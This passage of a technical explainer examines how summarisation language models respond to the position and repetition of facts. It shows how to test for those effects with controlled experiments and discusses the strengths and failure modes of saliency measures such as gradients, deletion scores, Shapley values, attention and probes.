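2. Put the target item in one early place, both early places, one late place or both late places. Fill the free places with different items of the same length.
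3. When the target appears once, use each of the two possible places equally often, so that its average position is the same as when it appears twice.
4. Repeat the test with a paraphrase as the second copy, and again with an unimportant item as the target.
5. Tell the model that the order is random and that any duplicates are accidental. Generate many summaries of each version, and record whether each one states the target fact in any words.

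The filler keeps the length constant and the other eight items in place, and the instruction removes any implied emphasis. But the input is less realistic, because a list of unrelated items is not much like an ordinary article.

Repeated runs are necessary to measure sampling noise, which can be large. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model summarise one CNN/DailyMail article 100 times with the same prompt, and the BERTScores ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. That range exaggerates the usual variation, since the standard deviation in a similar test on one article was only 0.035. Even so, comparing a single summary of each version could easily mislead.

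Suppose the test gave these invented inclusion rates:

| | Late | Early |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 30% | 45% |
| Twice | 42% | 55% |

The position effect is the average gain from moving the item early, and the repetition effect is the average gain from a second copy:

position = ((45 − 30) + (55 − 42)) / 2 = 14 points

repetition = ((42 − 30) + (55 − 45)) / 2 = 11 points

The interaction shows whether one cue changes the effect of the other:

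interaction = (55 − 42) − (45 − 30) = −2 points

Here, moving the item early helps slightly less when it appears twice. To judge whether such figures could be chance, one needs the standard error, which for either average effect is

½ × √(Σ p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the inclusion rate in each of the four versions and n is the number of summaries per version. With 100 summaries each, this comes to 4.9 points, so the 95% margin is about 9.5 points either way. The position effect of 14 is clearly above zero and the repetition effect of 11 only just. The margin for the interaction is twice as wide, at 19 points, so −2 means nothing. Narrowing it to 2 points would take about 9,100 summaries of each version.

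This calculation treats the summaries as independent. A thousand summaries of one set of items are evidence about only that set, so it is better to use many sets with a few runs each, calculate the effects within each set, and see how much they vary between sets.

### When the figures would show a spurious cue

The 14 and 11 points show that the model responds to position and repetition. These cues are spurious only if the item's importance stays the same when they change. To check this, researchers can give each reader one of the four versions and ask which items belong in a summary. If readers' choices are the same across versions, human judgement does not support the model's shift. If readers also favour early or repeated items, the result is ambiguous, because they may share the model's bias.

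The unimportant item provides another check. Suppose the main target is a hospital closure and the unimportant item is a repainted car park. If placing the car park early or repeating it raises its inclusion rate about as much as the closure's, the cues are promoting content that doesn't belong in the summary, which would be clear evidence against the model. If the car park's inclusion rate stays near zero in all four versions, the model screens items by content first, and the cues affect only which of the remaining items it includes. The effect on the closure would still be spurious but less harmful. If the model includes the car park as often as the closure, it isn't selecting by content at all.

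For repetition, the paraphrased copy helps to show what the model is responding to. If it raises the inclusion rate as much as an exact copy does, repeating the information is enough. If only the exact copy has an effect, identical text is the likelier cause. Both cues would be spurious, since neither copy adds information. If only the paraphrase has an effect, the first thing to check is whether it is clearer or more detailed than the original, by using it alone, once. If the inclusion rate in the late position were then 42%, the same as for two copies, the wording would explain the gain.

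Repeating the target can also make a model more likely to include it even if the model doesn't treat repetition as a sign of importance. A program that picked three of the 12 places at random would include the target 25% of the time when it appears once and 45% when it appears twice, because two copies have two chances. Repetition would still be a spurious cue, but deleting duplicates from the input could be enough to fix it.

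## What saliency measures can and cannot show

Researchers can measure whether moving or repeating a fact changes how often summaries include it, but this doesn't show which parts of the source the model used to write a particular summary. For that, they use saliency measures, which score each word or sentence of the source by its influence on that summary.

Saliency measures assign scores to pieces of text, not to properties such as position or repetition. If a summariser uses an article's first sentence, that sentence gets a high score whether the model chose it for its position or its content. No saliency measure can distinguish these cases using the original article alone, though it may help once researchers have moved or copied text within the article.

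### Gradients, deletions, Shapley values and attention

Let p be the probability that a summariser gives to the next token, given the source and the summary so far. The network represents source token i as a list of numbers, e(i), called an embedding. The input gradient is the rate at which p changes when those numbers change slightly:

g(i) = ∂p / ∂e(i)

The gradient g(i) is also a list, with one rate for each number in e(i). To get a single score, researchers take its length, ‖g(i)‖, or its dot product with the embedding, g(i) · e(i), which they call gradient times input.

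Integrated gradients compare the source with a baseline b, such as a row of blank tokens. They average the gradient over m steps from the baseline to the real input, then multiply it by the total change:

IG(i) = (e(i) − b(i)) · (1/m) Σ g(i), with each gradient taken at b + (k/m)(e − b) for k = 1 to m

With enough steps, the scores of all the tokens add up to the difference in p between the real input and the baseline.

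A deletion score, also called occlusion, is the fall in p when researchers remove or blank out token or sentence i:

D(i) = p(full source) − p(source without i)

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Start with an empty source, add its n parts in some order, and record how much p rises when part i goes in. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

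φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (p(S and i) − p(S))

S runs over every set of parts that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. A source with 20 sentences has about a million possible sets, so programs usually use only a sample of them.

Attention is a step in the network's computation, not a measure of effect on p. Each of a model's many attention heads compares the current token with every token it can see, gives each a match score s(i), and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

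a(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

The head's output is Σ a(i)v(i), where v(i) is the information that token i passes on.

These scores measure different things, so they can disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

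### Words that need the source and words that don't

Some words in a summary hardly depend on the source at all. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, therefore separated these words from the rest before computing any saliency scores. They studied versions of BART fine-tuned on XSum and CNN/DailyMail. For each word of a summary, they compared the full summariser's prediction with the predictions of two models that saw only the summary so far: BART before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned summariser with its source removed. The distance between two predictions was

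D(P, Q) = Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

summed over the vocabulary, so it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for predictions with nothing in common.

On XSum, both models without a source came within 0.5 of the full summariser for 17.6% of the words. About half of these were prepositions and determiners, but they also included "Obama" after "Barack". For 69.6%, neither model came that close, so the source mattered. For 2.1%, only the fine-tuned model did, often because of stock phrases in the training summaries, such as "letters from African journalists". For 2.5%, only the original BART did, which suggested that it had memorised some articles. A public web collection similar to the training data of such models did contain text from 4.46% of the CNN/DailyMail test examples.

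Xu and Durrett then looked for the source text behind the summary words that did depend on the source. In one example, the summary says that David Cameron urges Londoners to vote Conservative and criticises Labour's Sadiq Khan. For each of four words in this summary, the table shows the source word with the highest deletion score. It also gives the summary word's probability before and after adding that source word to an empty source, and before and after masking it in the full source.

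| Summary word | Top source word | Added to an empty source | Masked in the full source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron | minister | 0.01 → 0.90 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Sadiq | Khan | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.97 → 0.38 |
| mayoral | 100 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Khan | Jeremy | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

"Minister" was almost enough to produce "Cameron", but the model could also produce the name without it, presumably because other words in the article identified him. "Khan" was important for "Sadiq" but not enough to produce it. A single score per source word cannot show both how important the word is and whether it is enough on its own. The last row shows why the first stage matters, because a deletion score will always rank some source word first, even for a summary word the model could have written without the source.

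To compare the measures, the team took XSum words that depended on the source and tested each measure's highest-ranked content in four ways: showing the model only the top tokens, masking those tokens, showing only the top sentences, and removing those sentences. A good measure should find content that restores the original word when shown and makes it less probable when removed. Integrated gradients did best overall, with gradient times input close behind. Deletion scores did worse than the other measures when the test removed more tokens, even though the test also works by deletion. Deletion scores rate words one at a time, so they can miss a group of words when any one of them would be enough for the prediction.

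Some words also depend on a combination of sentences. In one article, a rider is about to retire her horse, but the summary states that the rider will retire. One word of that summary had a probability of 0.01 given one sentence alone, 0.00 given another alone and 0.63 given both. With duplication, by contrast, either sentence would be enough. For three-quarters of the words on CNN/DailyMail, a single well-chosen sentence was enough to give the word a probability of at least 0.95.

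### A summary paired with the wrong document

The opposite approach is to keep the summary and replace the source. In *Model Intrinsic Features of Fine-tuning based Text Summarization Models for Factual Consistency* (2023), Song, Park and colleagues gave fine-tuned BART models the beginning of a reference summary with either the right document or an unrelated one. They measured the average probability the models assigned to the summary's next word, counting only nouns, verbs and numbers, which usually carry the facts. The table gives the results on Newsroom, which neither model had trained on.

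| Model trained on | Type of summary | Right document | Wrong document |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Mostly copied | 0.775 | 0.085 |
| XSum | Mostly copied | 0.600 | 0.083 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Mostly rewritten | 0.222 | 0.058 |
| XSum | Mostly rewritten | 0.198 | 0.057 |

The probability fell less for the model trained on XSum, and Song and colleagues suggest that this model depends less on the document. But the two models scored almost the same with the wrong document. The probability fell further for the CNN/DailyMail model because it scored higher with the right document. It had trained on summaries that reuse more of the article's wording, so it may simply have been better at predicting copied text.

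The team also measured how much of the saliency fell on the summary itself instead of the document. They scored each token by multiplying its embedding by its gradient, number by number, and taking the length of the result. Then they computed

prefix saliency = Σ scores of summary tokens / Σ scores of all document and summary tokens

For an article with its own summary, about Nasa's plans for Mars, the share of saliency on the summary so far was 0.088. For the same article with a summary about a Microsoft games service, it was 0.294. On average, the share was higher with the wrong document on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum, so the model relied more on the summary so far when the document did not help. The share can rise because the summary tokens score higher or because the document tokens score lower, and the share alone does not show which happened.

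Giving a model the wrong document also differs from giving it no document, because the wrong one may still influence its predictions. In one example, the summary quotes an instruction to "make us a lot of" money, and the mismatched article is about birds called bee-eaters. The model's five most likely endings were honey, bread, tea, coffee and money. Replacing the whole document shows whether a model uses its source, but researchers would have to replace only the opening to find out whether the model depends on that part in particular.

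### Why duplicates mislead the scores

Suppose the probability that a summary includes a fact depends on the number of copies n of that fact in the source:

p(n) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3n − 2)))

For this summariser, p is the logistic function of 3n − 2, where n is the number of copies. Its value is 0.12 with no copies, 0.73 with one and 0.98 with two. The repetition effect, which is the increase in p from one copy to two, is therefore 0.25 by construction. The gradient of p with respect to n is 3p(1 − p).

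| | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion probability | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Fall when one copy is deleted | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of each copy | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Fall when every copy is deleted | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Adding a copy made the fact more likely to enter the summary, but the gradient fell by more than 90% because p is already close to 1, where a small change in the input barely affects it. The deletion score per copy also fell, because when one copy is deleted, the remaining copy keeps p nearly as high. Someone comparing these scores before and after the duplication could easily conclude that repetition had made the fact less influential.

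Deleting one of two copies of the fact reverses the experiment that added it, so the deletion score of 0.25 correctly measures the repetition effect. It is misleading only as a measure of how much the model depends on the fact, which is 0.86.

Shapley values are less misleading. A copy raises p by 0.61 if it is added first and by 0.25 if it is added second, so each copy scores the average, 0.43, and the two scores sum to the full 0.86. Integrated gradients give the same split here if the path from the baseline introduces both copies at the same rate. Each copy's score still falls from 0.61 to 0.43 when the sentence is repeated, so researchers have to add the copies' scores together before comparing.

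In this example, using the log-odds instead of the probability avoids the vanishing gradient. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal 3n − 2, so their gradient is 3 for any number of copies. But suppose one copy is enough, so that p is 0.12 with no copies and 0.98 with one or two. Deleting either of two copies then changes neither the probability nor the log-odds, so both copies get a deletion score of zero. The summariser has no repetition effect, but it depends heavily on the fact. Shapley values again give each copy 0.43.

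Attention has a similar problem because its weights must add up to 1. If four tokens have equal match scores, each gets 25%. Adding a copy of one of them with the same match score lowers each token's weight to 20%, but the two copies together get 40%.

The best remedy is to delete all copies of a fact together, as well as one at a time. Exact copies are easy to find, but finding paraphrases requires judging which sentences state the same fact. Deleting every mention also leaves a larger gap in the text, which worsens the side effects of editing.

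### Position profiles

Averaging saliency scores over many texts gives a profile of influence by position. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, from January 2026, does this for every layer of four language models: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. It uses layer conductance, which applies the idea of integrated gradients inside the network. For position s in one layer,

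C(s) = Σ ∫ (∂f / ∂h) × (∂h / ∂α) dα

Here h is one of the layer's values at that position, f is the model's raw score for the next word, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the input changes from blank to the real text. The sum is over all the layer's values at that position.

The researchers moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that the same words appeared in every position. If influence were spread evenly, the last two positions would have 20% of it. They had about 30–40% in the early layers, and by the final layer the last word had nearly all of it. The first two positions had a smaller advantage, which faded after the early layers. The profiles of influence by position correlated above 0.99 across eight texts and a version of one text with its words scrambled. The researchers conclude that the pattern comes from the models rather than the texts.

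The result for the final layer follows from the design of these networks, which compute the next word from the last position of that layer alone. By then, the last position has collected information from earlier words through attention, so a high score there shows where the network holds the information, not which word supplied it. The stability across texts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging over every word in every position removes most of the effect of content. If the measure itself were biased towards certain positions, that bias would also remain after scrambling. The study covers next-word prediction from ten words, with a partial check at 50, so it provides little evidence about how a model selects facts from an article.

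Heavy attention to the first tokens may also have nothing to do with their content. A head's weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant the weight has to go somewhere, and in many models it goes to the first tokens. A token's contribution also depends on v(i), the information it passes on. If the first token gets 70% of the weight but its v(i) has a length of 0.1, its contribution has a length of 0.07. Another token with 30% of the weight and a v(i) of length 2 contributes 0.6, more than eight times as much. In a prompted summariser, an instruction often precedes the article, so the first tokens may not come from the article.

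Saliency measures can favour certain positions even when position is irrelevant. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two small language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so neither the tokens nor their positions should have mattered. They trained each model ten times on each of three datasets and recorded which token each of six measures ranked first. They then compared the results with an even spread, scoring the difference from 0 (none) to 1 (the largest possible).

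The plain gradient gave the least even results in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. For ModernBERT on sequences of commas and full stops, its distance from even was 0.66, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the results. All the measures were applied to the same trained networks, so a gap this large must come at least partly from the measures.

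Kamp and colleagues also tested a task with a real signal, deciding whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text had three sentences that all gave the same answer, presented in all six orders. BERT and ModernBERT were almost always right. Most measures scored the last sentence slightly higher in BERT, and position biases were generally smaller in ModernBERT. A summariser's position profile therefore needs to be compared with one from the same model and measure on inputs where position carries no information.

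### Importance inside the network

Zhou and colleagues come closest to connecting saliency with what summarisers select. Like Trienes and colleagues, they vary the length of the summary, and they measure a word's importance by the share of ten summaries that include it. They used seven models (two Llama, four Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1) to generate 274,330 summaries of 3,000 news articles, 819 chats and 100 French customer service calls.

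About half of the scored words appeared in only one of the ten summaries, and 6–8% appeared in at least eight. The frequently included words were mostly names and words for the main events. The language models' rankings were similar, and they were more alike within a model family than among models of the same size. Rankings based on the human reference summaries fell between those of the models and the three simple baselines. The baselines used the text's opening, word counts or TextRank (a method that ranks words by their connections to other words).

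Zhou and colleagues measured position by averaging word positions, from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end, with each word weighted by its importance. On CNN/DailyMail, the baseline built from the opening scored 0.23, and the language models were less biased towards the opening. Zhou and colleagues think this probably reflects an understanding of content, but it could equally result from selecting words throughout the text for bad reasons. The measure also handles repetition poorly, because a word that occurs at both the start and the end counts as being in the middle.

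The attention analysis added up the attention each word received from the rest of the prompt as the model read it. For some heads in the middle and later layers, the resulting word rankings had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with those from the summaries. A second score measured how well each head picked out the ten most important words, where 1 is perfect. For the smallest Llama model on chats, the best head scored 0.77, but 505 of the 512 heads scored at least 0.5, so 0.5 is probably easy to reach.

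Adding up attention this way also favours early text, because causal masking lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If each of four tokens spreads its attention evenly over those it can see, the first receives a total of 1.08 from the others, the second 0.58, the third 0.25 and the last nothing. News summaries also favour early words, so some of the agreement could arise even if attention were unrelated to importance. A simple correction would be to divide each total by the number of tokens that could have attended to that word.

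The third analysis used probes, which are small separate networks that learn to predict each word's importance from the numbers inside the summariser. They worked best on the middle and later layers. A probe can succeed because it is good at finding patterns in any set of numbers, so Zhou and colleagues also ran probes on copies of the models with randomised weights. The probes on the real models scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than those on the randomised copies, on the same 0-to-1 scale, and beat TextRank.

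The control shows that training gave the models information that helps predict importance, but not what that information is. A trained model can distinguish a person's name from a preposition, which a random model largely cannot, so part of the gain may come from recognising names, which summaries usually include. The probes also averaged a word's occurrences, which hides any difference between a first mention and a second.

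A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the summariser uses it. To test for use, researchers would have to change the information inside the network and see whether the summary changes. Zhou and colleagues leave this test to future work.

### Testing the measures themselves

One way to test a saliency measure is to make a change that shouldn't affect the explanation. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, replaced words with others that play the same role. When a model predicts "she" after "The nun bought the son a gift because", the saliency scores should be distributed in much the same way if "woman" replaces "nun" and "boy" replaces "son". They also trained a smaller model to imitate the original and compared the two models' scores.

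The table gives the range of correlations for a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input.

| | After changing words | Between original and smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.37–0.55 | 0.10–0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48–0.54 | 0.22–0.45 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60–0.78 | 0.57–0.69 |

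SmoothGrad was the most consistent measure here, but often the least consistent on two older types of network. A consistent measure can also be wrong, since one that always gave the first word the highest score would pass both tests perfectly. Low consistency between the two models does not necessarily mean the measure is wrong, because the smaller model may reach the same answers in a different way.

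Planting a cue that the model is known to use gives a more direct test. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for programs that classify film reviews and online comments:

1. Invent two marker words that never occur in the data, and a rule such as "whichever marker comes first decides the label".
2. Insert the markers into copies of real examples, label them by the rule, and add them to the training data.
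3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first model gets nearly every marked example right and the second only half of them. The first must then be using the markers.
5. Count how many of the tokens that a saliency measure ranks highest are the planted markers.

The experiments used three datasets and three rules, one with a single marker and two with pairs of markers. The table gives the range of scores across the nine combinations of dataset and rule. A score of 1 means that the measure always ranked the markers highest. An LSTM is an older, recurrent type of network.

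| | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients (masked or unknown-word baseline) | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The simplest measure was the best for BERT but unreliable for the LSTM. For BERT, averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduced the result to below 0.5.

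The plain gradient found planted words very well in BERT, but it also had the strongest position bias of the measures Kamp and colleagues tested. These results are compatible if gradients pick out a strong cue when there is one and otherwise reflect position. Integrated gradients did best on BART in Xu and Durrett's tests but only moderately well on BERT here, so a good result on one model is not enough to justify using a measure on another.

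Researchers could also plant a cue in summarisation by training a summariser to include whichever sentence contains a marker, then check which measures find the marker. A position rule, such as "always use the fourth sentence", would be harder to use in such a test. A good measure would highlight the fourth sentence of every article, but the highlights in a single article would look the same if the model had chosen that sentence for its content. Bastings and colleagues kept to rules about words partly because highlights suit such rules better than more abstract ones.

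### Tiny changes or unfamiliar inputs

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word's embedding, which usually doesn't produce the embedding of any other word. It may not predict the effect of removing the whole word or sentence, as the example with two copies shows. Deletion makes a change of a realistic size, but it may leave a text unlike anything the model saw in training. The fall in probability may then be due partly to the lost information and partly to the unusual input. Integrated gradients don't completely avoid either problem, since they pass through blends of real and blank text, and Shapley values rely on sources with most of their sentences missing.

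One solution is to train the model on text with parts missing. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B to reconstruct text in which random tokens had been masked. Masking a token to compute a deletion score then gives the model input similar to its training data. BART's original training also included masked text, which may be why Xu and Durrett found that it performed well on partial sources. For a model without such training, removing whole sentences at least leaves the others grammatical.

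Masking a sentence removes both its content and its place, so a deletion score doesn't test position alone, even when the model saw masks during training. Training with masks also doesn't solve the problem of duplicate sentences.

### Combining saliency with behaviour

Inclusion rates measure what the summariser does, so they should come first. Saliency can help explain a change in them, but a saliency pattern without such a change is weak evidence of a spurious cue. The table assumes that the edits are sound and that each experiment includes enough summaries to detect a change of interest.

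| Inclusion of the fact | Saliency | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises when the fact moves early | The fact's score rises by more than on inputs where position is irrelevant | The model relies on position |
| Stays the same when the fact moves | Scores favour the opening | The measure, or processing that doesn't affect selection |
| Rises when the fact moves early | Scores don't change | The model relies on position and the measure misses it |
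| Rises with a second copy | The score of each copy falls | The model responds to repetition, and the fall comes from the measure |
| Stays the same with a second copy | Deleting either copy does nothing, but deleting both removes the fact | The model uses the fact but ignores the repetition |

For the case in the second row, it can help to run the measure on a copy of the model with randomised weights. If the same preference for the opening appears, it must come from the measure or the network's design, since the copy has learned nothing about summarising. If the preference disappears, training has produced some difference between positions, but the unchanged inclusion rate suggests that this difference doesn't determine what gets into the summary.

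Agreement between several saliency measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them share the same weaknesses. For instance, gradient times input and integrated gradients both rely on gradients. The plain gradient and the deletion score also both fell in the example with two copies. If a gradient and a deletion score have both passed a planted-cue test on the same summariser, their agreement is better evidence than agreement among five untested measures.

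Deletion scores are most useful when researchers compute them on inclusion rates instead of single tokens, because they are then the results of an experiment on the model's behaviour. Suppose the same sentence appears early and late in a source, and 90% of summaries include its fact. If deleting the early copy lowers this to 50% and deleting the late copy lowers it to 70%, the deletion scores are 40 and 20 points. The 20-point difference between them is also the difference between the inclusion rate when the sentence appears only early (70%) and when it appears only late (50%). Because the wording is identical, this difference directly estimates the position effect, as long as the sentence makes equal sense in both places.
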